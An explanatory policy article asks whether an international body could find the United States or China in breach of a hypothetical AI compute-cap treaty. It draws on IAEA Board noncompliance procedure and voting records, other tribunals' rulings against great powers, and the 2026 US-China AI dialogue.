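# Could an International Body Find a Major AI Power in Noncompliance?

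## What is a finding of noncompliance, and who could make one about AI?

A finding of noncompliance is a formal decision by an authorised international body that a state has broken a specific obligation. The best-known procedure is that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not turn civilian material into weapons. No body has comparable authority over artificial intelligence. As of December 2026, no treaty limits how powerful an AI system the United States or China may build, so any account of how either could be found noncompliant has to draw on older institutions and draft agreements.

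Suppose, though, that such a treaty existed and capped training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model, at 10^27. That cap is realistic, since GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes a reference band of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, drawn from rules in South Korea, a Chinese framework and a draft US bill. Those texts use the threshold to select models for extra scrutiny, whereas the imagined treaty would forbid exceeding it.

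Inspectors then learn that a data centre in one of the two countries ran 300,000 AI chips for 120 days. If each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training achieves 40% of that peak, the total is:

300,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 120 × 86,400 ≈ 1.24 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about a quarter over the cap. The government replies that the data centre trained two unrelated models, one after the other, each at about 0.62 × 10^27 and each legal. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but not on whether to count one training run or two, and somebody has to decide.

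### The four steps

Under the IAEA's model, a case would go through four steps: evidence, a report by the secretariat (the permanent staff, including inspectors), a decision by a board of member states, and referral to another body that can order penalties. Article XII of the IAEA's 1956 Statute covers all four, most of them in paragraph XII.C.

The first step is for inspectors to gather evidence. They have "access at all times to all places and data" that the Statute puts under safeguards, and to the people who work there. The state may send its own officials along, provided they do not slow the inspectors down. This access depends on an agreement with the state, because the Agency applies safeguards only to projects it assists or where states have asked for them. Under the fullest standard type, a comprehensive safeguards agreement, inspectors check both the correctness and the completeness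 of what a state has declared, as UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains. For AI, they would check whether a declared data centre did what its logs show (correctness) and whether there are any undeclared data centres (completeness). The dispute over whether there was one run or two is about correctness, and is probably the easier kind.

Next, the inspectors "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General", who heads the secretariat and "shall thereupon transmit the report to the Board of Governors". Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls this process, in theory, "clear, straightforward, and automatic". In practice, there is more room for discretion. Before anything reaches the Board, the secretariat can ask the state for clarification, which UNIDIR treats as a normal part of the system. Under the Board's rules of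 procedure, the Director General must also urgently raise any fact that "may require its intervention", and a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2011) interprets these rules as leaving the choice of what to report largely to him. In the data-centre case, he would have to judge whether an unresolved argument about counting is noncompliance or an open question. The Board appoints him for four years and has authority over his work, and the accused state would very likely have a seat on it.

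Each outgoing IAEA Board designates, among others, the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" to sit on the next 35-member Board. An AI agency with an equivalent rule would always seat the United States and China. Each Board member has one vote, and a simple majority of those voting decides most questions, so a finding needs 18 votes if all 35 vote. Under the IAEA Statute, a member two years behind on its dues loses its vote, but a member whose own conduct is on the agenda does not.

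At this third step, the Board calls on the state to remedy at once "any non-compliance which it finds to have occurred". This wording makes the Board's finding separate from the secretariat's report. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, an article that breaks XII.C into numbered steps, also lists the finding separately.

Once the Board finds noncompliance, it "shall report the non-compliance" to the UN Security Council, the General Assembly and every member of the Agency. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, responding to an IAEA report that described two new Iranian breaches, stresses that the word "shall" makes reporting to the Security Council mandatory. This argument works only if the secretariat's report counts as the finding, and under the Statute's text it does not. The duty to refer arises only after the Board itself has found noncompliance, so a majority that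 wants to avoid a referral can decline to make a finding without breaking any rule. In the data-centre case, it could ask for more logs, note the government's explanation and put the item on the agenda of the next meeting.

If the state fails to correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board can itself cut off assistance and call for the return of materials. The General Conference, where all members sit, can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote if the Board recommends it. But XII.C refers throughout to the "recipient State", meaning one that received nuclear help from or through the Agency. If a state designs its own models and builds its own data centres, an AI board would have no assistance to cut off or materials to take back.

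### Acts that resemble a finding

Governments and newspapers use "found in violation" loosely. At least four other acts can look like a finding from outside.

| Act | Who issues it | What it might look like in the data-centre case |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of noncompliance | An authorised board, by vote | The board decides that the state exceeded the cap, and must then refer the case |
| Critical resolution | A board or an assembly of all members | Members express concern and ask for the training logs, without deciding whether a breach occurred |
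| Court judgment | Judges, usually in a case that another state brings | The court rules that two back-to-back runs on the same chips count as one |
| Technical rating | The secretariat | The annual report lists the data centre's declared compute as "not confirmed" |
| Accusation | One government | A rival publishes satellite images and announces a violation |

A resolution can criticise a state harshly without triggering any further action. The IAEA's General Conference, for example, may discuss any matter within the Statute and make recommendations on it, but a recommendation does not lead to a referral. A court has more force but is useful for fewer questions. Article XVII of the IAEA Statute sends unsettled disputes about the Statute's interpretation or application to the International Court of Justice, unless the parties agree on another route, and the Board may ask the same court for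 an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises it. Judges would be well suited to deciding whether training counts as one run or two, which depends on what the treaty means, but much less useful for establishing whether a hidden data centre exists.

Technical ratings cause the most confusion, partly because of their vocabulary. The IAEA's yearly Safeguards Implementation Report gives the Board inspectors' results, which PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training resource from a US national laboratory, calls "verification findings". Nobody votes on these. The secretariat can also give a state the "broader conclusion", which UNIDIR describes as a conclusion about the peaceful use of all the state's nuclear material. Lacking that conclusion does not mean the Board has found the state in breach. The difference is harder to see when the secretariat writes bluntly.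 One of the two Iranian breaches that New Paradigms Forum discusses was a failure to submit design information for a planned reactor at Darkhovin, which the IAEA's report called "inconsistent with its obligations". That wording is close to a verdict, but under XII.C the Board still had to decide whether to act on the report.

Of the items in the table, only accusations already occur in AI diplomacy. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that on 8 September 2026 three US government bodies accused six Chinese AI companies of "distillation", which means training a model on another model's outputs. Beijing responded, then went ahead with AI talks the same month. No third party had the authority to examine the evidence, so the charge remained one government's word against another's.

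### Where US-China AI diplomacy stands

The United States and China have no binding limit on frontier AI and no inspectorate. Their dialogue on AI dates from September 2026. On the 20th, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) connects the timing with a near miss that had just become public. In the spring, US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly suggested that it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks. In Global Times' *China,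 US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry described the exchange as part of the two countries' trade consultations.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on 25 September that Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week had closed without a formal AI agreement. By the next day, both governments had announced more modest measures. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

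Neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, therefore classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The incident channel would supply only a small part of the first of the IAEA's four steps, limited to what the state with the incident chose to send.

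Even that part is unsettled. Huxiu reports an open disagreement over who decides what counts as a serious national security threat, and over whether one side may set the threshold for an alert alone. In early October Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, proposed that the November agenda cover a shared grading of risks, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and some way of dealing with a side that fails to report. That last item, though only a commentator's proposal, is the nearest thing in the public discussion to a noncompliance procedure. In mid-November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that official statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

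Bessent had by then proposed one more item, an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, in a speech on 10 November, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said it covered "any military decisions" and later said it covered any "major military operation", which is a very different rule. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" but mentions no military rule. A board needs a specific obligation to apply, and a treaty lawyer would struggle to find one in these accounts.

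The two governments also disagree about what kind of institution should exist. Trump opposed global AI regulation at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, and restated that position in September, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Chatham House, the London think tank, judges that China cannot accept outsiders' access to model weights and training processes despite its support for the UN, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next round of talks, and argued that the talks should move on to what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet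 again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Why two states matter so much

The United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI, by Chatham House's account. It puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and expected Chinese investment at $98 billion for 2025. A cap would measure computing power rather than spending, and the American figure leaves out public money. The figures probably overstate China's position in computing. Bessent said in November that the best Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200, and that China's own chips are "probably many years behind". He is an interested party, but his government's export controls are meant to produce that gap.

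The two countries are closer in model quality. Huxiu, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, reports that the top American model leads the top Chinese one by 39 points on a public ranking where users compare answers. A model with that lead wins about 55% of head-to-head comparisons. In September, seven or eight of the top twenty models on the same ranking were Chinese, although American models held the first six places. An agreement that didn't include both countries would fail to cover much of what it was meant to control.

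An AI agreement would have to inspect the strongest states first, whereas under nuclear safeguards those states mostly inspect others through the IAEA. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection, but does not require it of the five nuclear powers it recognises, which include the United States and China. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counted six cases of safeguards noncompliance up to that year, all under this system (the IAEA Board's voting record has its own section).

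Many of the governments voting on the data-centre case would also be customers of the accused. The IAEA's Board can threaten to stop assistance because many states want nuclear help, but states that want help with AI mostly get it from American or Chinese suppliers. Chatham House describes developing countries as dependent on the two countries for technology, and finds that middle powers' anxiety about access has already made them less keen on strict rules. The one obvious means of pressure on either country is Washington's control of chip exports to China, which the US Commerce Department tightened again on 16 November. But the United States is the other main suspect, and Bessent himself reports a "paucity of orders" from China for the chips it may still buy.

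## Has the IAEA Board ever found against a great power?

The Board has never found a great power in noncompliance, if that means one of the five states with permanent Security Council seats (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), which are also the five recognised nuclear powers. It has found six other states in noncompliance since the IAEA opened in 1957. The five have avoided such a finding mainly because they have promised the IAEA so little, not because the Board is too timid to act against them. Since 2022 it has passed seven resolutions over Russia's war in Ukraine, and Russia voted against every one.

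### Who sits on the Board

Under Article VI of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member in any of eight world regions where none of the ten is located. These designated members hold 13 of the Board's 35 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 by regional quota: five from Latin America, four each from Western Europe and Africa, three from Eastern Europe, two from the Middle East and South Asia, and one each from the Far East and from South East Asia and the Pacific. Groups of regions share the last two seats.

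An elected member serves two years and cannot stand for the next term. A designated member serves one year, but the Board can designate it again indefinitely. North America has no elected seats, so the United States sits on the Board only because the Board keeps designating it. The Statute contains no test for which states are "most advanced", so the outgoing Board decides, and its members include the states that benefit.

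Smaller states disliked the allocation of Board seats from the start. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the arrangement to a 1955 US draft that proposed 16 seats, only six of them elected. Israel complained that no major organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method". Burma feared a monopoly, and India warned of "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Egypt wanted countries that claimed superiority in atomic energy to prove it, but the Statute did not include this requirement. The negotiators settled on 23 seats, and later amendments enlarged the Board.

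When China joined in 1984, the members raised the number of technological leaders on the Board from nine to ten. Mayhew links this change, which did not enter into force until 1990, to a seat for China. A 1999 amendment on the elected seats has still not taken effect because two-thirds of all members must accept it. An AI agency's first seating formula could therefore last for decades, even though rankings in AI change within months. Its founders would also have to choose how to rank countries, and chips owned, compute used and model quality might each produce a different list below the top two.

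### What majority a finding needs

A finding needs a simple majority of the governors who vote yes or no, though published accounts disagree on this. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, states that a resolution needs two-thirds of the 35-nation Board. That would be 24 votes, but the resolution it describes passed with 23.

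Article VI.E of the Statute requires a two-thirds majority to set the size of the budget and leaves other questions to "a majority of those present and voting", unless the Board decides otherwise. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require two-thirds for a few other matters, such as appointing the Director General or changing the rules, but not for findings of noncompliance. Under Rule 38, governors who abstain count as not voting, and under Rule 46 a tied proposal fails.

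The figure of 18 votes therefore applies only when all 35 governors vote yes or no. When the Board found Iran in noncompliance in June 2025, only 22 governors voted yes or no, so 12 votes in favor would have been enough. In 2011 the Board found against Syria with 17 votes, fewer than half its seats. In theory, one vote could carry a resolution if only 24 governors, the minimum for a quorum, were present and the other 23 abstained.

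A government that depends on the accused can abstain, which lowers the number of yes votes needed and can let a finding pass without that government's support. Abstaining does little to hide its position, though, because governors vote by show of hands, or by roll call if one of them asks. The rules reserve secret ballots for elections.

Two other rules could affect a case against a strong state. The Board can, by simple majority, add new categories of decision to those that require a two-thirds majority. The accused state's allies might try this just before a vote, but they would need a majority, which would already be enough to defeat the finding. Once the Board has rejected a proposal, it cannot reconsider it for four months unless two-thirds of those voting agree. A sponsor that misjudged its support and lost the vote would therefore give the accused state several months' relief.

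### The findings so far

The table lists every state the Board has found in noncompliance, with second findings in separate rows. It shows votes as for, against and abstaining, but omits the counts for the two earliest cases.

| State | Year | Vote | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | – | Yes |
| Romania | 1992 | – | Yes, for information only |
| North Korea | 1993 | 28–2–4 | Yes |
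| North Korea (second finding) | 2003 | 31–0–2 | Yes |
| Libya | 2004 | Consensus | Yes, for information only |
| Iran | 2005 | 22–1–12 | Yes, in February 2006 |
| Syria | 2011 | 17–6–11 | Yes |
| Iran (second finding) | 2025 | 19–3–11 | Yes, in September 2026 |

Some of these cases were easy. Romania's post-communist government asked the IAEA to look into its predecessor's secret work, and Libya had just renounced its weapons programme. Iraq had lost a war, and the Security Council was already forcing it to disarm. Only North Korea, Syria and Iran contested the charge from a position of some strength.

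North Korea, Syria and Iran each had a great power on their side at some point. China voted against the 1993 finding on North Korea, and China and Russia both opposed the findings on Syria in 2011 and Iran in 2025. All three findings passed anyway, because no member of the Board has a veto. In every contested case with a count in the table, the yes votes also exceeded two-thirds of those cast, so a two-thirds requirement would not have changed the result. No case about a great power's own conduct has come before the Board, so the table doesn't show whether it would find against one.

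### Why the nuclear powers have so little to breach

Although the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from inspection, each has signed a voluntary-offer agreement with the IAEA. The United States' agreement entered into force in 1980 and China's in 1989. The offers were partly meant to ease the commercial concerns of countries such as West Germany and Japan, which worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors.

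Under a voluntary offer, the state lists the civilian facilities it is willing to open to inspection, and it never has to list its weapons plants. The IAEA then selects some of the listed facilities to inspect, usually only a few, because its budget is limited and it has little to learn from counting uranium in a country that may legally build bombs. The state may later remove a facility from the list, or nuclear material from a facility, as long as it follows the notice procedure.

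A government could still breach its agreement by falsifying the accounts of a selected plant or removing material without notice. But it has no reason to, because it can withdraw the same material openly. For these states, the IAEA therefore concludes each year only that material in the selected facilities either stayed in peaceful use or was withdrawn from safeguards as the agreement allows.

The absence of findings against the five nuclear-weapon states is weak evidence about the Board's courage, because those states were not subject to the limits that other states can be found to have broken.

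In the data-centre case, a voluntary offer would let the accused government choose which data centres inspectors could see. It could take one off the list before starting a large training run, and the dispute over whether there was one run or two would never arise. An AI treaty built this way could operate for decades without a finding of noncompliance, and that record would not be evidence that the parties were respecting the cap. To be worth enforcing, an AI agreement would have to bind the United States and China as tightly as comprehensive safeguards bind Japan or Brazil, which is an authority the IAEA has never had over any of the five nuclear-weapon states.

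### Iran and the fifteen-month wait

The Board also has more freedom after a finding than the word "shall" in the Statute suggests. On 12 June 2025 it voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in noncompliance. The case concerned man-made uranium particles at undeclared sites in Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad. UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards* reports that Tehran had given no technically credible explanation for them. In the resolution, published by the IAEA (2025), the Board "[f]inds" that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constitute "non-compliance with its obligations under its Safeguards Agreement".

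That finding triggered the duty to report to the Security Council, but Article XII.C sets no deadline. Israel began bombing Iran the day after the finding, the United States joined in, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The Board met in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026 without sending the report. In November it passed a resolution, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, demanding full compliance. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on resuming inspections, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The June vote was 21 to 3 with 10 abstentions, according to Russia's state-owned Vesti.ru (2026). Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) reported that the Board again did not refer Iran to the Security Council.

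The IAEA Board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. The vote came almost fifteen months after the Board's 2025 finding of noncompliance. After its first finding against Iran, in September 2005, the Board took just over four months to report the country. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the later finding to June 2026, but the resolution of that month, published by the IAEA (2026), only recalls the finding from 2025.

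The sponsors' explanation for the delay is awkward. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, they told the Board that it had "a mandatory obligation" to report findings of noncompliance, then listed the meetings at which it had put off doing so. A companion statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), calls the report a "procedural step" and the delay a matter of "patience and prudence". Neither statement identifies a rule that permits a delay, but the Board faced no legal consequence for waiting.

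The sponsors concluded that waiting had not improved Iran's cooperation. By September 2026 inspectors had no access to any nuclear facility in the country. But the delay may have won votes. The same 35 states voted in November 2025, June 2026 and September 2026, since new Board members take their seats only after the General Conference each September. Support rose from 19 to 21 to 23, and abstentions fell from 12 to 10 to 8. Undecided states may have been persuaded by the sponsors' patience or by Iran's refusal to admit inspectors.

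Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said that about a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). He also argued that there was no noncompliance to refer, because American and Israeli attacks had created the conditions the Board complained about. Arms Control Association reports that Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis". Russia or China can veto any new penalties in the Security Council.

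A board dealing with a major AI power could use the same gap. It could find that a data centre had exceeded the cap, then delay the report to give the government time to open its logs or shut the model down. This would give the board some leverage, which an automatic referral would remove. But it would also let a nervous majority make a finding and never act on it. To prevent that, negotiators would have to write a deadline into the treaty.

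### Seven resolutions about Russia

The Board has come closest to judging a great power in its response to the war in Ukraine. Russian forces took control of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, Europe's largest, in early March 2022. The Board passed its first resolution on 3 March that year, its fourth in March 2024 (Reuters, *IAEA Board calls on Russia to leave Zaporizhzhia, two years on*, 2024), and its seventh and latest on 5 March 2026 (Murphy, *US opposes IAEA board resolution condemning attacks on Ukraine's power grid*, 2026).

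| Date | Vote | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2022 | 26–2–5 | Dangers of the invasion to nuclear sites |
| 15 September 2022 | 26–2–7 | Russia to cease all actions at the plant |
| 17 November 2022 | 24–2–7 | Russia to withdraw from the plant immediately |
| 7 March 2024 | 20–2–12 | Return of the plant to Ukrainian control |
| 12 July 2024 | 20–2–12 | Strike on a children's hospital |
| December 2024 | 22–2–10 | Attacks on the power grid, with no mention of Russia |
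| 5 March 2026 | 20–4–10 | Attacks on the power grid |

Russia and China cast the only two votes against each of the first six resolutions. The early majorities were larger than the one that found against Iran in 2025, and the first three resolutions would have passed even under the two-thirds rule that FDD describes. Poland and Canada drafted the September 2022 resolution. The Polish government's *The IAEA Board of Governors calls upon Russia to cease all actions* (2022) reports that the Board deplored Russia's "persistent violent actions against nuclear facilities in Ukraine". World Nuclear News' *IAEA board calls for Russia to hand over control of Zaporizhzhia* lists the seven abstainers as Egypt, South Africa, Senegal, Burundi, Vietnam, India and Pakistan. Russia's mission said of the resolution that "the majority of humanity refused to support it".

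The Board also stretched its subject matter to reach Russia. It could take up the hospital strike because the hospital received IAEA support for treating cancer patients, according to SpaceWar's account of the July 2024 vote. Russia has argued that the Board exceeded its powers, at least over the Zaporizhzhia plant. Its ambassador in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in March 2024 that the states in favour "obviously went beyond the mandate of the board and the entire agency" (World Nuclear News, *IAEA governors resolution on Zaporizhzhia criticised by Russia*). Under the Board's rules, however, the governors themselves vote on whether they are competent to adopt a proposal, so a state without the votes to defeat a resolution will usually lose that vote too.

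Support for the resolutions fell as the war went on, and their language softened. The December 2024 resolution was the first on Ukraine since the invasion that did not directly mention Russia, according to Ukrinform's *IAEA Board of Governors condemns attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure*. The March 2026 text was also weaker than earlier ones, according to Murphy, and this time the United States and Niger joined Russia and China in voting no. The United States called the resolution "unnecessary" and said it did not help achieve peace, but did not dispute that attacks on the grid endangered nuclear plants.

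That vote is probably the most informative of the seven for AI. The United States, Russia and China were on the same side, and they lost by 20 to 4. Britain, France, Canada and Australia all voted against the US position, and South Africa, which had abstained in September 2022, voted in favour. US allies will evidently defy the United States on a nuclear question when they care enough. But they were criticising attacks on Ukraine, and it would be much harder for them to vote to declare the United States itself a violator. The large majorities of 2022 may also be partly because the resolutions required so little. None imposed a penalty or sent a case to the Security Council.

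Russia did not comply. The Board recorded in September 2022 that Moscow had ignored its first call, and in November that it had ignored the later one too. By 2024 the Russian foreign ministry was calling demands for the plant's return an infringement of Russia's sovereignty, since Moscow claims the surrounding region. The IAEA's General Conference has also taken up the matter, with shrinking margins. It voted 69 to 6 with 33 abstentions in 2023, and 62 to 7 with 46 abstentions in a later vote, according to Nuclear Engineering International. When another draft came before the conference in September 2026, the foreign ministry called it legally and politically void and said Russia would not carry it out, the Moscow newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported.

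Yet Russia kept working with the secretariat. It has let IAEA staff stay at the plant since September 2022, and in 2024 its foreign ministry thanked Director General Rafael Grossi for his efforts. By 2026, according to an EU statement to the Board, Grossi had arranged six local ceasefires for repairs, and the plant had lost all outside power 18 times since the invasion. Russia also stayed in the IAEA, whereas the United States suspended its participation in 1982 over a vote about Israel. Russia seems to have found it easier to ignore the resolutions than to fight the IAEA.

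None of the seven is a finding of noncompliance. In the texts on the plant, the Board "calls upon", "deplores" and "expresses grave concern". The Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, but it made no such finding about Russia, so the duty to report under Article XII.C never arose. A finding would also have been hard to justify, because Russia's voluntary offer covers facilities that Russia chooses to list, and Zaporizhzhia falls under Ukraine's comprehensive agreement. Seizing another country's power station violates the UN Charter, but the Board has no authority to enforce it. The seven "pillars" of nuclear safety that Grossi accuses Russia of endangering are principles he set out, and no state has a treaty obligation to him to respect them.

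If inspectors could not account for uranium at Zaporizhzhia, the matter would fall under Ukraine's safeguards agreement, although Russian troops control the site. The Board would probably not blame Ukraine. But an AI treaty could put responsibility on the wrong state even without a war, because American and Chinese companies also train models in data centres abroad. If the treaty made each state answerable only for computing on its own territory, a company could exceed the cap in a third country, and any finding of noncompliance would be against the host country.

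## Which other international bodies have found against great powers, and what followed?

Courts, trade panels, technical agencies and a council of governments have all found against the United States, China or Russia. The accused state could not outvote or veto the decision in any of the cases below. Its response depended heavily on the subject. The United States and China have usually changed their trade rules after losing, but they rejected rulings about armed force and territory.

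| Case | Who decided | Could the accused vote or block? | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: attacks on Nicaragua (1986) | International Court of Justice | No | Refused to pay and vetoed enforcement |
| United States: steel tariffs (2003) | World Trade Organization (WTO) | No | Lifted the tariffs within a month |
| China: limits on rare-earth exports (2014) | WTO | No | Removed the limits in 2015 |
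| China: South China Sea (2016) | Five arbitrators | No | Rejected the award |
| United States: hidden company owners (2016) | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Joined the discussion but did not stop the low mark | Passed a disclosure law, then exempted domestic companies |
| China: hidden company owners (2019) | FATF | Joined the discussion but did not stop the low mark | Made companies report their owners from 2024 |
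| Russia: oversight of airline safety (2022) | Staff of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | No | Kept the disputed aircraft flying |
| Russia: flight MH17 (2025) | ICAO Council | No | Appealed |

### A council of governments rules on flight MH17

The MH17 decision is the closest parallel to a finding by the IAEA Board, because governments, not judges, made it. ICAO is the UN agency for international aviation, and its Council had 36 member states at the time. *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (2021) describes the Council as a treaty body with executive, administrative and dispute-settlement functions. The governments that adopt technical standards for airlines can therefore also rule on complaints against one another.

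On 17 July 2014, a surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in March 2022. On 12 May 2025, ICAO announced that the Council had voted that Russia had breached Article 3 bis of the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation. The article prohibits states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between member states.

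Russia could not vote because it had lost its Council seat in the October 2022 election. It could not have voted even with a seat, because Article 84 of the convention bars Council members from voting on disputes to which they are parties. The same rule kept Australia, which had a seat, from voting on its own complaint. The IAEA Statute has no equivalent rule.

Russia withdrew from the proceedings in 2024, but the Council continued without it. On 18 September 2025, Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in a case against Australia and the Netherlands. Its foreign ministry said that appealing did not mean recognising any of the Council's acts in the matter, RBC-Ukraine reported.

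Russia's appeal challenges nearly every part of the Council's decision. Russia argues that the Chicago Convention does not apply in armed conflict, because Article 89 preserves states' "freedom of action" in war, and that the Council therefore had no jurisdiction. If the judges accept that argument, they will not need to decide who fired the missile. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) lists fallback arguments about the standard of proof, the handling of evidence and whether the act was attributable to Russia. Russia also argues that the Council ordered remedies beyond its powers, according to the Centre for International Law's *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2025).

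The Article 89 argument should worry anyone drafting an AI treaty, because governments will probably want an exception for war or national security. A state accused of exceeding a compute cap could use that exception to contest the board's authority before anyone examined the training logs.

Russia's complaint about the evidence is more predictable, since the Council has no crash investigators of its own to send to a war zone. AP reported Moscow's objection that the Council relied on a criminal investigation led by the Netherlands, an "interested party", with facts mostly from Ukraine. That investigation concluded that the missile system came from Russia and probably belonged to the Russian army's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. Russia suggests that separatists captured the system from Ukrainian forces, according to JURIST's *Russia files appeal against UN Aviation Council MH17 decision*.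 In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible for the downing. Russia had stopped taking part in that case, so it did not contest the evidence at the final hearing. Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, has summarised the judgment's approach to evidence for prosecutors.

The appeal is still far from a decision. The court gave Russia until 29 June 2026 to file its written case, and Australia and the Netherlands until 29 January 2027 to answer. Four days before Russia's deadline, Maxim Musikhin, head of the foreign ministry's legal department, said Russia would file soon and a long oral stage would follow, according to РИА Новости's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026). On 5 November the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said the case had reached the merits and the Council's decision was "frozen", according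 to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026).

Article 86 of the Chicago Convention suspends the Council's decision against Russia over MH17 until the court rules on Russia's appeal. Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, has called the appeal "deplorable" and again demanded reparations, according to Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal*, but for now Russia has no enforceable duty under the decision to pay them. The Council voted almost eleven years after the crash and more than three years after the complaint, and the appeal then added at least another year and a half. If an AI treaty suspended findings in the same way, a government could keep using a disputed model throughout the appeal.

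Russia has stayed in ICAO, but its standing there has suffered, probably more from the war in general than from this decision. When ICAO members filled four additional Council seats in November 2026, Russia did not stand, following joint opposition from Ukraine, the United States and European states, according to UNN's *Украина и партнеры дожали* (2026). The Russian foreign ministry responded that it hoped the larger Council would be "more professional and effective", and cited MH17 as an example of the Council's politicised decisions, RT's *Россия рассчитывает на повышение эффективности Совета ИКАО после расширения* (2026) reported. Russia has treated the IAEA in much the same way.

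### Two judgments that the losers rejected

Russia is at least asking judges to overturn the MH17 decision. The United States and China have each walked away from a tribunal altogether.

Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in April 1984 over American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. It could sue because the United States had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1946, which let other states that had done the same sue it without asking its permission each time. Expecting the case, the United States announced three days before Nicaragua filed that its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states. The judges held that the United States had promised six months' notice of any such change, so the case could go ahead.

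The United States contested jurisdiction in Nicaragua's case and withdrew in January 1985 only after losing on that question. The National Interest's *Can China Really Ignore International Law?* incorrectly describes it as refusing to take part in the proceedings at all. In October 1985 the United States gave notice that it was ending its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction, which it has never restored. The notice came too late to affect Nicaragua's case.

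In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled, by 12 votes to 3 on the main points, that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the contras and by mining Nicaragua's harbours. It held that the United States owed compensation. The American judge dissented, but he had one vote of fifteen and did not represent his government.

The UN Charter lets a state that wins such a case ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did, and in October 1986 eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling for compliance. The United States vetoed it, and Congress approved another $100 million for the contras the same year.

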